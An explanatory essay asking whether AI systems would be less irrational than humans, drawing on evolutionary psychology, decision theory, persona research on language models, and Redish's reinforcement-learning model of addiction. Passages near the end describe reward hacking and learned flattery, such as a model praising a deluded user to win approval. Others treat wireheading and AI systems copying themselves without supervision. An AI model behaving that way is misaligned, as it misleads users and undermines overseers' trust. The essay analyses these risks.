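# Would intelligent machines be less irrational than humans, and would focused artificial personalities be more reliable?

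## The argument and its terms

Whether intelligent machines would behave less irrationally than people is a question for psychology and evolutionary biology as much as for computer science. Here, an agent is irrational if it defeats its own goals, or if its beliefs or choices break the rules of logic, probability or consistent preference. This definition applies to both people and programs because it concerns only what the agent does, not whether it feels anything.

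One line of argument answers yes. Its supporters trace phobias, addictions and a good deal of ordinary foolishness to the history of the human species, which machines lack, and they expect machine minds with a single purpose to be dependable but narrow. It runs in five steps:

1. Many human irrational behaviours are by-products of evolution.
2. Machines do not share that evolutionary history.
3. Machines would therefore lack those behaviours.
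4. A mind built around one purpose has fewer competing drives than a human mind, and is more reliable for that reason.
5. Reliable but narrow minds are therefore the likely outcome.

The steps of the argument come from different writers, who do not all accept the other steps. The evolutionary starting point appears in *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*, an essay by Pievani, a philosopher of biology at the University of Padua. He writes that people descend from animals that had to decide fast about food, threats and mates. Quick and often wrong judgements kept those animals alive, and their descendants still judge that way even when they have time to think. Strictly speaking, this is a mismatch, a trait that helped ancestors in their surroundings but does harm in present ones. A by-product is a trait that natural selection did not favour directly but that came along with one it did. In this argument,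 "by-product" loosely covers both, and evolutionary psychiatrists dispute whether clinical disorders fit either description.

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich gives the plainest reason to expect machines to differ from people: they "would lack an evolutionary past like ours". But he is writing about immorality. Favouring one's own tribe can be cruel and still serve one's goals, so a machine without the vices Dietrich lists could still reason badly. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies the same idea to reasoning. An artificial general intelligence, a program able to take on most tasks, "might never have the biases in the first place", whereas an upload, a human mind copied into software, would start with human biases and have to edit them away. Whether a machine shares human history therefore depends on how people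 make it.

*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) is the clearest source for the step about competing drives. Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, describes the human mind as a bundle of specialised programs, each clever in its own domain and stupid outside it, which sometimes conflict. He was once halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, torn between staying put because he was terrified of falling and moving because he needed to reach safety. A mind without the terror would have climbed. According to IdeaFestival's *For Computers, Consciousness Would be "Bug-as-Bug"*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wants a similar focus in a self-driving car, which should attend to the road with inhuman concentration and never think back to the garage.

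The claim that most machines will be of this kind is a forecast about what people will build and buy. *Should we fear AI* (2015), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, predicts that most systems in wide use will be motivated mainly by whatever purpose their engineers gave them, because few people would buy machines with animal emotions. The post predates the language models that take on almost any written task, and it leaves open how broad an engineered purpose can be. Critics also doubt that a dependable machine must have some compensating flaw. *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares the hope for such a flaw to a film script by dodos in which the human invaders turn out to have a fatal flaw.

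### The missing premise

Even if evolution gave people their irrational behaviours and machines did not evolve, it follows only that machines will not get those behaviours from evolution. They might get them some other way, as a person who has never smoked can still develop lung cancer. To conclude that machines would lack the behaviours, the argument also needs the premise that nothing else in making or running a machine produces them.

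Older writing mostly leaves this premise unstated because it looked obvious. *A machine in the likeness of a human mind* (2015), also from SelfAwarePatterns, comes close to stating it. Its author remarks that a laptop will not behave like an insect unless someone "painstakingly programs it to", and that nobody yet knew how to do that even for an ant. The point is a good one for software that people write line by line, but it is much weaker for systems that learn, because they can pick up behaviour that no programmer chose or even noticed.

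The behaviours might come from several sources, including the machines' designers. Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, attributes to Steven Pinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jeff Hawkins the view that artificial minds would lack the "baser" human instincts, and replies that a company or an army could program those instincts in. He thinks corporate machines are likely to be aggressive and selfish. Those traits need not be irrational, but designers could equally program in a badly chosen fear or craving.

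Limited computing power may also explain some human irrationality. Sotala cites research in which people who scored higher on general intelligence were less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one had seen it coming). The finding suggests that some human errors come from shortcuts that a mind takes when it lacks the computing power for the full calculation. This makes Sotala optimistic about machines, which could have far more computing power than a brain. But every machine has some limit, and it will also need shortcuts for calculations beyond that limit.

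Goals themselves can also go wrong. Sotala describes wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. In his example, an upload distressed by the deaths of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are still alive, and then may not want to repair the damage. This failure requires only that a mind can produce the signal of success without achieving the goal, so a mind with no animal ancestry could have it too.

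None of this shows that machines will share every human failing. A program with no body, for example, has no evident reason to fear heights. The premise may well be true of only some behaviours, so it makes sense to examine each kind separately.

### What "irrational" covers

Three different things go by the name, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

Errors of reasoning are faults in getting from evidence to belief. In Sotala's example, someone who wants to know how much a company will grow in the next five years often answers an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. Any system that forms beliefs can make this sort of mistake.

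An agent has inconsistent preferences when its choices contradict one another. Pievani notes that shoppers prefer meat labelled 80 per cent lean to meat labelled 20 per cent fat. The two labels describe the same meat, so a shopper who pays more for one is responding to the wording when the choice should depend on the contents. Any agent that makes choices can show this fault, and an experimenter can test a program for it by asking the same question in two forms.

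Another kind of irrationality is behaviour that a person wants to stop and cannot. A smoker throws away his cigarettes at night, intending to quit, and buys more in the morning. Phobias are similar. A man may know that the spider in the bath is harmless and still be unable to enter the bathroom. His belief about the spider is correct and his stated preferences may be consistent, but he cannot do what he has decided to do. The argument's description of competing drives fits this kind of irrationality best. It is also the hardest kind to look for in a machine, because the observer must first establish what the machine was trying to do.

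A choice may violate the definition's requirement of consistency and still meet its other requirement by advancing the agent's goals. Provine (2015) argues in *Irrational Machines and Humans* that irrational acts can push people out of unproductive ruts and towards creative solutions, and Pievani thinks that reacting on instinct is often the most rational thing to do. Removing every habit that breaks a rule of logic would therefore not necessarily make a machine more successful.

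Mental illness and irrationality overlap only in part. A compulsion to wash one's hands forty times a day is irrational because it defeats the sufferer's own goals, and a fixed delusion is irrational because it resists evidence. But many people see a psychiatrist because of suffering or loss of capacity, such as low mood, exhaustion, sleeplessness or failing memory. A woman with severe depression who stays in bed because every movement takes great effort may be reasoning soundly about what she can manage that day. Hearing voices is primarily a disturbance of perception, and some of the beliefs that follow may be reasonable inferences from a false experience. Much irrationality also occurs in people with no disorder. A machine that reasoned flawlessly would therefore be free of the irrational part of mental illness, but whether it could have anything like the other parts would depend on whether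 anything in it corresponds to mood, fatigue or perception.

### How a language model is made

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind today's chat assistants. How they are made bears directly on the missing premise. Developers train them in stages, which are described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

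In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the program repeatedly guess what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Its internal settings are adjusted slightly after each round of guesses. Guessing well requires more than remembering phrases. To continue a worked answer to 347 × 28, the program needs some method of multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference while David secretly wants the same job, it needs to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

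After this stage, the model continues documents, often when the user wanted an answer. The developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant replies well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to score well in ways the developer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is closely related to Sotala's wireheading.

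Irrational behaviour can enter at each stage. A program that learns to predict human writing also learns to reproduce the mistakes in it, and one that learns to maximise a score may acquire habits that no human ever had. Although such a model has no ancestors, evolution may have shaped it indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the reply included the phrases "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

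Marks and colleagues explain replies like that one with the idea of a persona, a character whose voice and attitudes the model has learned from text and can act out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more precisely as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A speaker with a single persona may still write formally at work and casually to friends, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what the speaker will do. On the account that Marks and colleagues favour, the model learns a vast number of characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds the worry that the Assistant is a mixture of many speakers, with values that nobody intended.

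Some evidence suggests that this material forms early and lasts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked four traits using persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to increase or reduce a trait. In OLMo-3, an openly published model, the vectors were present within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Post-training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the underlying pattern. These findings suggest that a developer who wants a focused artificial personality, with one fixed character and a limited range of tasks, is choosing among characters the model has already learned.

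Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of a model's behaviour the persona account explains. Some failures look human. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if in a panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions tended to be worse when it did. Other failures look unlike anything a person would do. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out privately that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that training gave it a bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no sums. Neither evolution nor imitation of people explains that error well.

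### Reliability and accuracy

The claim is that single-purpose minds would be more reliable, which is different from being more accurate. Reliability means responding to the same task in the same acceptable way each time. Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed across all tasks.

Two hypothetical systems each attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. System A gets eight of the tasks right on every attempt and the other two wrong on every attempt. System B has an 80 per cent chance of success on any attempt at any task. After a week with System A, a user knows which two tasks to give to someone else and can stop checking the other eight. With System B, the user has to keep checking every task indefinitely, because the chance that it performs a given task correctly five times running is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

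*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. For each task, let *p* be the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. For System A, every *p* is either 1 or 0, so each task contributes 1 and the score is 1.0. For System B, every *p* is 0.8 (given enough attempts), so each task contributes 0.6² and the score is 0.36.

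The formula gives a perfect score to a system that fails a task every time, so it captures only part of reliability. System A, for example, is reliable on eight tasks but predictably fails two. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether performance holds up when instructions are reworded or a tool is faulty, whether the system's stated confidence matches its success, and how much damage its failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) emphasizes damage because most failures of autonomous systems are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and an average would obscure the catastrophic ones.

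Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own range. The argument for focused minds depends on this being possible, and on the narrowing of a mind's purpose being what causes the reliability. Fewer drives would remove conflicts like the one on Tooby's cliff, but System B could have a single purpose and still fail at random.

One side holds that machines would be saner than humans because they have no evolutionary past, and that focused machines will prevail because they are the most dependable. The other holds that learning systems develop irrational habits of their own or pick up ours from the text they learn from, and expects general machines to displace focused ones. The two sides disagree about whether human disorders are leftovers of evolution and whether a narrow task or a fixed character makes models steadier. They also disagree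 about whether current models show fewer biases than people, whether they show anything like addiction or breakdown, and whether their failures become less erratic as they improve.

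## The view that machines without an evolutionary past would be saner than people

The case for saner machines rests on two independent claims. The first is that the human mind evolved piecemeal, so an engineer starting afresh could leave out its faults. The second is that inconsistent choices waste resources, so a capable machine would have reason to get rid of any inconsistency it found in itself.

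### The mind as a patchwork

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the first claim at length in his book *Kluge* (2008). He thinks the human mind is a kluge, engineers' slang for a clumsy solution that works surprisingly well. *Disassembling the Mind* (2010), a review of the book, credits the word's popularity to Jackson Granholm, who in 1962 defined it as "an ill-assorted collection of poorly matching parts, forming a distressing whole".

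Marcus compares natural selection to climbing in a mountain range, where height stands for how well a design helps its owner survive and reproduce. Each generation can take only a small step, and only uphill steps tend to spread. A population can therefore get stuck on a foothill, because the route to the higher summit runs down through a valley where descendants would be worse off than their parents. The human spine still suits an animal that walks on four legs, and the human retina is back to front, which leaves a blind spot in each eye. An engineer could replace such parts with better ones. Marcus explains in an interview, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Why our brains are so clumsy* (2008), that evolution can only modify what is already there.

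Marcus applies the same reasoning to thought. People have an old set of mental processes that are fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and a newer set that are slow and deliberate. The newer set did not replace the old one, which often prevails when the two conflict. Marcus thinks this is why people take a pleasure today at the expense of next year. Life was so uncertain for ancestral animals that those living for the moment left more descendants. He thinks human memory has a similar history. It brings up whatever resembles the present situation, which helped animals find food and avoid danger, but it is bad at producing a particular fact on demand. A computer gives each item an address and goes straight to it. Marcus calls this "postal-code memory" and regrets that it never evolved.

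Wood (2009), in *The human mind as a flawed creation of nature*, quotes the list of faults near the end of Marcus's book. The list includes confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), inadequate self-control and "vulnerability to mental disorders". Marcus concludes that no intelligent designer would have produced such a mind and that its faults are "relics, leftovers of evolution". He is arguing against creationists, but his point also applies to machines, which do have designers and so should not have these relics.

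That inference is less secure because software can contain kluges too. Wood first met the word, spelled "kludge", among software engineers at the company Psion, and he notes that engineers prefer to avoid kluges when they have enough time. When they are short of time, they patch what they have. A banking program with thirty years of patches is also a product of its history, although the bank can replace it.

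### Flaws that a machine might share

Marcus's critics accept that the mind makes mistakes but argue that he is too quick to call them kluges. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, an essay from 2026, gives four possible explanations for an apparent flaw. It may be a true kluge, an adaptation that looks odd but solves a real problem, a trade-off for doing something else well, or a mismatch between an old habit and new surroundings. The explanation matters because a machine would escape some of these flaws but not others.

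In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) reply directly to Marcus. They accept that the retina is a kluge but think clear cases are rare. They argue that only a limited number of biases come from rules of thumb, and that those rules usually work well. For example, if someone is asked which of two foreign cities is larger and has heard of only one, picking that one is a good strategy. The rule sometimes fails, but a machine with equally little information could hardly do better.

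Other biases arise because one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Haselton and colleagues call these error management effects. One of their examples is that people hear approaching sounds as closer than they are. Suppose jumping aside needlessly does 1 unit of harm and being hit does 100. If the chance of being hit is *p*, staying put has an expected harm of 100*p* and jumping has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Jumping is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, it is still right to jump, even though 19 jumps out of 20 are unnecessary. A delivery robot facing the same harms should jump aside just as readily, whatever its origins.

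Haselton and colleagues suspect that many of the most famous biases come from the experiments themselves. Researchers may set problems in a form that people never meet in ordinary life, such as abstract probabilities, or judge the answers by a questionable standard. If a particular bias comes from the experiment, people don't have the flaw that a machine would supposedly avoid.

Trade-offs are harder to judge, because the critic has to say what a better design would have sacrificed. Liddle and Shackelford (2009), in *The Human Mind Isn't Perfect*, point out that a hard disk stores information more reliably than a brain but has a nominal life of about five years. They also object that Marcus has no clear idea of a perfect design, since a perfect eye might have no blind spot but might also have night vision or fire lasers. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* raises the same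 issue of trade-offs for postal-code memory, which takes up space and takes time to search.

The essay also cites an experiment in which forgetting helped a machine learn. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman tried to teach grammatical relationships to a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The network failed when it had a large memory. When Elman made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually lengthened its memory, it learned the rules. One small network is weak evidence about memory in general, but it shows that a limit that looks like a defect can sometimes help a system learn, even if the system did not evolve.

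According to the essay, several experiments in Marcus's book also failed when other researchers repeated them, including one in which people supposedly walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The book's discussion of mental illness relies largely on thought experiments, so it gives little support to the idea that mental disorders in particular are evolutionary leftovers.

Machines would probably still avoid true kluges and traits that suited early human life but not modern life. They would have no special protection against mistakes that come from acting on little information, having limited memory, or guarding against the more harmful of two possible errors.

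### What digital minds could do without

Sotala is more careful than Marcus about where biases come from. He begins his list of "human handicaps" with faulty heuristics and limited computing power, which he expects a digital mind to overcome by rewriting its methods. He then lists two kinds of bias that have more to do with living among other people.

People tend to treat every mind as human. They think of God or an artificial intelligence as if it had a human mind, even when experimenters tell them not to. Sotala suggests that this happens because other people were perhaps the most important part of our ancestors' environment, and reading their intentions correctly could decide who prospered. We even misjudge our own minds. Calm people often overestimate how much self-control they will have when they are upset or aroused. The tendency to treat minds as human may also explain why someone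 feels sure that a clever machine must be vain or easily frightened.

The other kind is socially motivated thinking. Some psychologists have proposed that people evolved to hold beliefs that win them friends, whether or not the beliefs are true. For example, someone who sincerely expects to succeed will find it easier to recruit allies. Sotala thinks a mind without this bias could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories. A machine with no allies to win would have no use for flattering beliefs, but it might have a use for them if people kept or discarded it according to how much they liked its answers.

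Sotala's boldest suggestion is that machines might avoid the procrastination, boredom and burnout that people experience. An artificial general intelligence might not need boredom at all, and an upload could save a copy of itself while fresh, then replace its tired self with the copy. In a commentary on his paper from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the writer admits that he often fails to learn new skills because of distraction and weakness of will, and adds that machines "need not face such motivational obstacles". Designers don't have to include boredom, but boredom also gets people to abandon hopeless tasks, and a program with nothing like it might keep repeating the same failed step.

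A mind also takes a risk when it changes its own motives. It might fall into the self-deception that Sotala calls wireheading, or make itself worse at pursuing its original goals. Sotala suggests that the mind could first try to prove mathematically that a change leaves its goals intact, or make altered copies of itself and test them thoroughly.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known list of advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints all ten, and freedom from bias is not among them. Five concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a microprocessor performs about two billion cycles a second. Human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information, and brains tire after a few hours of work. The other five concern software,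 such as the ease of copying a program or of sharing what one copy has learned with the others.

Two items on Bostrom's list come close to the claim that machines would be saner than people. One is that transistors are more reliable than neurons, but a computer whose parts never fail will still carry out a bad rule. The other, editability, is more relevant, because an engineer can change a program and see what happens far more easily than a surgeon can change a brain. This would make a machine's faults easier to repair, but it doesn't mean the machine would have none.

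Sotala concedes that many of the advantages he lists, including overcoming biases, shrink if digital minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify. Intelligence might have a compact theory, or it might be more like a collection of special tricks, in which case a digital mind would itself be something of a kluge and could be slow to improve.

### Why inconsistency is expensive

The second claim does not depend on how a mind came about. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine able to improve itself would tend to make its preferences consistent, because inconsistent ones waste resources. The usual illustration is the money pump, in which an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the item it started with and less money.

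Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A, and a trader offers to swap A for C for 1 dollar. The agent prefers C, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C, again for a dollar, and the agent pays because it prefers B. Finally the trader offers A for B, and the agent pays a third dollar. It now has A again but is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

No scale of value could describe these preferences. If *u* is the value the agent puts on each item, its choices require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), so A would have to be worth more than itself. An agent with consistent preferences would have refused at least one of the swaps.

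People lose money in a similar way even without a cunning trader. A smoker who keeps trying to quit buys a packet every day and goes to bed with none. His preferences change with the hour, whereas the agent in the example holds all of its preferences at once, but both lose money. The smoker knows this but keeps buying cigarettes because he cannot rewrite the part of himself that wants them. Omohundro's argument depends on a machine being able to rewrite the equivalent part of itself.

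Many writers have gone much further and concluded from money pumps that a sufficiently capable agent must maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), objected that no theorem supports this conclusion. The famous theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, but not that an agent which breaks one of the conditions will lose money.

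One of those conditions is completeness, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Many people's preferences don't meet this condition. A woman may be unable to rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and may still be unable to if the Lisbon job pays an extra 100 dollars a year. If she valued the two original jobs equally, the extra money should make her prefer Lisbon, so her preferences are incomplete.

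This seems to leave her open to a loss. She could swap Lisbon with the bonus for Oslo, since she does not prefer either, and then swap Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus, which is plainly worse than what she started with. Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has already turned down Lisbon with the bonus, so she refuses the second swap. The policy does not force her to rank the two cities.

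In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, another philosopher, concluded that the argument fails to show that advanced machines will act as expected-utility maximisers, although understanding why it fails helps in deciding how to describe them.

An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it acts on them and someone offers the right trades, it can pay for a series of swaps and end up with what it had at the start. An agent that notices the loss and can alter itself has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and so do its owners, whose money it is losing. Experiments are needed to find out how consistent the preferences of current models are. Consistent preferences also don't guarantee good sense, because a machine that has them could still hold false beliefs about the effects of its actions.

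### Whether machines could evolve drives of their own

The argument also assumes that machines will stay outside natural selection. Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, thinks they will not. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Berglas replies that in the long run only the goal of continuing to exist lasts.

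Berglas gives the example of a group of superintelligent machines that all make paper clips. Through a programming error, one of them loses the goal of making them and is left with only the goal of existing. Because it puts no resources into paper clips, it eventually outcompetes the others and replaces them. Berglas compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, which a skilful person can do for a while before the pencil falls. He does not expect the result to resemble a human being. He says a program that never dies of old age does not need children, and therefore does not need parental love.

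A drive to survive is not irrational in itself. Sotala, following Omohundro, notes that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, since an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue one. A machine could work this out without having evolved, and it could give up its survival when the goal required it. A drive becomes irrational when it persists despite no longer serving the agent's purposes, as Tooby's terror did on the cliff. If machines evolved blindly for long enough, Marcus's reasoning about patchwork minds would apply to them too, and they might end up with evolutionary leftovers quite unlike ours.

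Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection already applies to AI. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine* and then criticise it. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit them. He argues that AI meets these conditions because systems differ from one another, companies keep some and drop others, and new systems take features from old ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies and countries to produce selfish machines.

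Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but argue that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill those that attack people. The resulting traits depend on who does the selecting. When people with foresight decide which animals reproduce, the animals come to have the traits those people want, and the same should hold for software. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign whole parts at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

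Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition need not undermine this view. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that the comparison with AI is imperfect. A nuclear reactor, for example, can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand well, while a general AI system has far more uses and its makers understand much less of what happens inside it.

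Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. They compare this to a domestic animal that escapes, chooses its own mates and goes feral, so that natural selection takes over again. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army could select software for killing.

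Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about selfishness, as long as people control which systems get copied. But their reply is not enough to support the claim about sanity. Breeders get the traits they select for, but sometimes they also get traits they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding when a dormant gene became active again. They also quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who choose among models by their answers and scores are in much the same position, and may keep models with habits they never looked for.

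## The view that machines would have irrational habits of their own, or ours

The argument that machines would be less irrational than humans assumes that nothing in making or running a machine produces irrational habits. Critics say such habits can come from faulty rewards, from the shortcuts that any mind with limited time must take, and from the fears and excuses in the human writing that language models learn from.

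### How a program learns what to expect

Many programs that learn from rewards use temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to. After each step, it calculates the prediction error, which is the gap between the reward it received and the reward it expected, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the result.

The neuroscientist David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, illustrates this with a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets two will be keener to use the machine again, and someone who gets none will be less keen. Someone who gets one has nothing to learn, even though the soda is just as enjoyable.

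In the simplest case, a situation leads straight to a reward *R*, and the program estimates the situation's value as *V*. The prediction error is *R* − *V*, and the program adds a fixed fraction of that error, the learning rate, to *V*. (The full method also counts later rewards and gives less weight to delayed ones.) Suppose the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0. The first error is 1, so the estimate rises to 0.1. The second error is 0.9, so the estimate rises to 0.19. After 10 trials the estimate is about 0.65, and after 50 it is above 0.99. Learning practically stops by then because there is almost no error left.

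Animal brains seem to use a similar rule. In 1992, Wolfram Schultz's team reported that cells releasing the chemical dopamine fired in a burst when an animal got an unexpected reward, but not when a cue had predicted the reward. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues recognised that a prediction error should behave this way. If brains and programs share a learning rule, it may fail in the same ways in both.

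### Redish's model of addiction

Redish described one such failure in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in *Science* in 2004. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, through its chemistry. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the brain receives a signal that things went better than expected, however well it had predicted the drug. Redish added this signal, *D*, to the learning rule:

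error = the larger of (*R* − *V* + *D*) and *D*

The error from a drug can therefore never fall below *D*, however high the estimate rises, whereas the estimate for an ordinary reward rises until it cancels the error.

If the drug signal is 1, there is no other reward, and the learning rate is still 0.1, each dose adds 0.1 to the estimate. The estimate reaches 1 after 10 doses and 10 after 100 doses, and it keeps rising as long as the doses continue. If the drug also gives an ordinary reward, the estimate rises faster at first.

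Redish's own simulations used a much weaker drug signal of 0.025 and an ordinary reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would reach 1 after about 35 doses, much as it would for any ordinary reward. Each further dose would add only 0.0025, so reaching 2 would take another 400 doses. This fits the usual course of addiction, in which people first take a drug because it is rewarding and only gradually become compulsive.

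The simulated user still chose a large enough alternative reward over the drug, and it took less of the drug when the cost went up. But as costs rose, its drug use fell only about half as steeply as its use of natural rewards. With enough experience, it turned down larger rewards for the drug's smaller one. Redish concluded that addiction is "inherently irrational", whereas some economists have argued that addicts rationally maximise value over time.

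He doubted that the value of a drug really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he reduced the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent with every dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations behaved in much the same way. He also left out withdrawal, tolerance and the large differences between individuals.

### Tests of the model in rats

In an effect called blocking, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone if it then sees the light and hears the tone together before the food arrives. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Under the model, a drug should always produce an error, so Redish predicted that rats would learn about the tone when the reward was a drug.

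Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found blocking with drugs too. In 2010, researchers trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever would keep gaining value with every dose, but the results did not fit that prediction either.

In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues suggested that the model might apply only to some animals. Most people who take drugs do not become addicted, and most rats in these experiments stop pressing the lever when the drawbacks become too great. When Jaffe's team tested rats with food and with nicotine, all showed blocking for food and most showed it for nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show it for nicotine. This supports the model as an account of the minority who become addicted, but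 it is one result from a subgroup and needs to be repeated.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a later model that can account for blocking with drugs. The model gives an action separate values at different levels of the decision system, so a person can reject a drug in their abstract plans while their lower-level preferences still favour it. According to the paper, earlier models wrongly predict that punishment has no effect even on new users. Animals become indifferent to punishment only after prolonged use.

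These experiments bear on whether the model explains addiction in animals. They matter less to the question of whether a machine could have the same fault, because the arithmetic of the learning rule implies that it could. Any program that learns by this rule will overvalue an action if the action adds to the error signal in a way that the program's expectations cannot cancel.

### Faults that need no drug

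Redish came to think that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, several of which involve no chemical. One is habit. A rat that presses a lever for cheese may be planning ("the lever gives me cheese, and I like cheese") or acting from habit ("pressing the lever is good"). If experimenters make cheese nauseating, a rat that is planning will stop pressing. After long training, rats tend to keep pressing, because their pressing no longer depends on what the lever delivers. Learning programs that store the value of each action, but not its consequences, have the same weakness. The stored value changes only with new experience, so the program can keep repeating an action after the reason for it is gone.

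Impatience is another cause of irrationality, and machines may be able to avoid it more easily. People and animals discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as the rewards get closer. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by (1 + the delay in days). A reward of 10 today is worth 10, while a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5, so the person takes the 10. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards would have been worth about 0.91 and 1.25, and the person would have planned to wait for the 15. Similarly, a smoker can sincerely plan to quit next week but keep smoking when the time comes.

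Standard temporal-difference learning instead multiplies value by a fixed factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the 15 tomorrow is worth 13.5 and beats the 10 today. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the preference never reverses. A machine that discounts this way would avoid the smoker's mistake. A machine that combined several discount rates might still make it. In his 2004 simulations, Redish reproduced the human pattern by adding together several such discounts.

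In 2007, Redish and colleagues also built a simulated gambler. It raised its estimate of a bet's value after a win, but it tended to classify a loss as belonging to a different kind of situation, so the loss did not count fully against the bet. Near misses and surprise wins affected it strongly, and the team used it to model how human gamblers explain away losses and believe they can control chance. The program shows that these faults can occur without evolution or a drug to cause them. But because its designers were trying to reproduce human gambling, it is not evidence of how often a program would develop them by accident.

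### Reward hacking and seized rewards

A machine can learn from a score that measures the wrong thing, even though no chemical can flood its reward system. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning against building superintelligent machines, compares the result to a squirrel hiding nuts. The squirrel doesn't need to understand winter. Its ancestors survived because they had an urge to hoard, which was much easier to evolve than the ability to plan. Training likewise strengthens whatever produces a good score soonest, which may be a crude impulse that usually works.

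The page's main example is flattery. Developers want a model that helps people, but they often train it on people's approval of its answers. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user press thumbs-up" fit most training examples equally well. If people tend to approve of praise, the model may learn to flatter, and may keep flattering a user who has a delusion and needs someone to disagree.

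Reward hacking differs from Redish's model, in which the drug user's brain has learned to expect more from the drug than it is worth. An AI model that flatters may have accurate estimates, because flattery does earn a high score. Its prediction error then falls to zero, so it stops learning and keeps the wrong behaviour.

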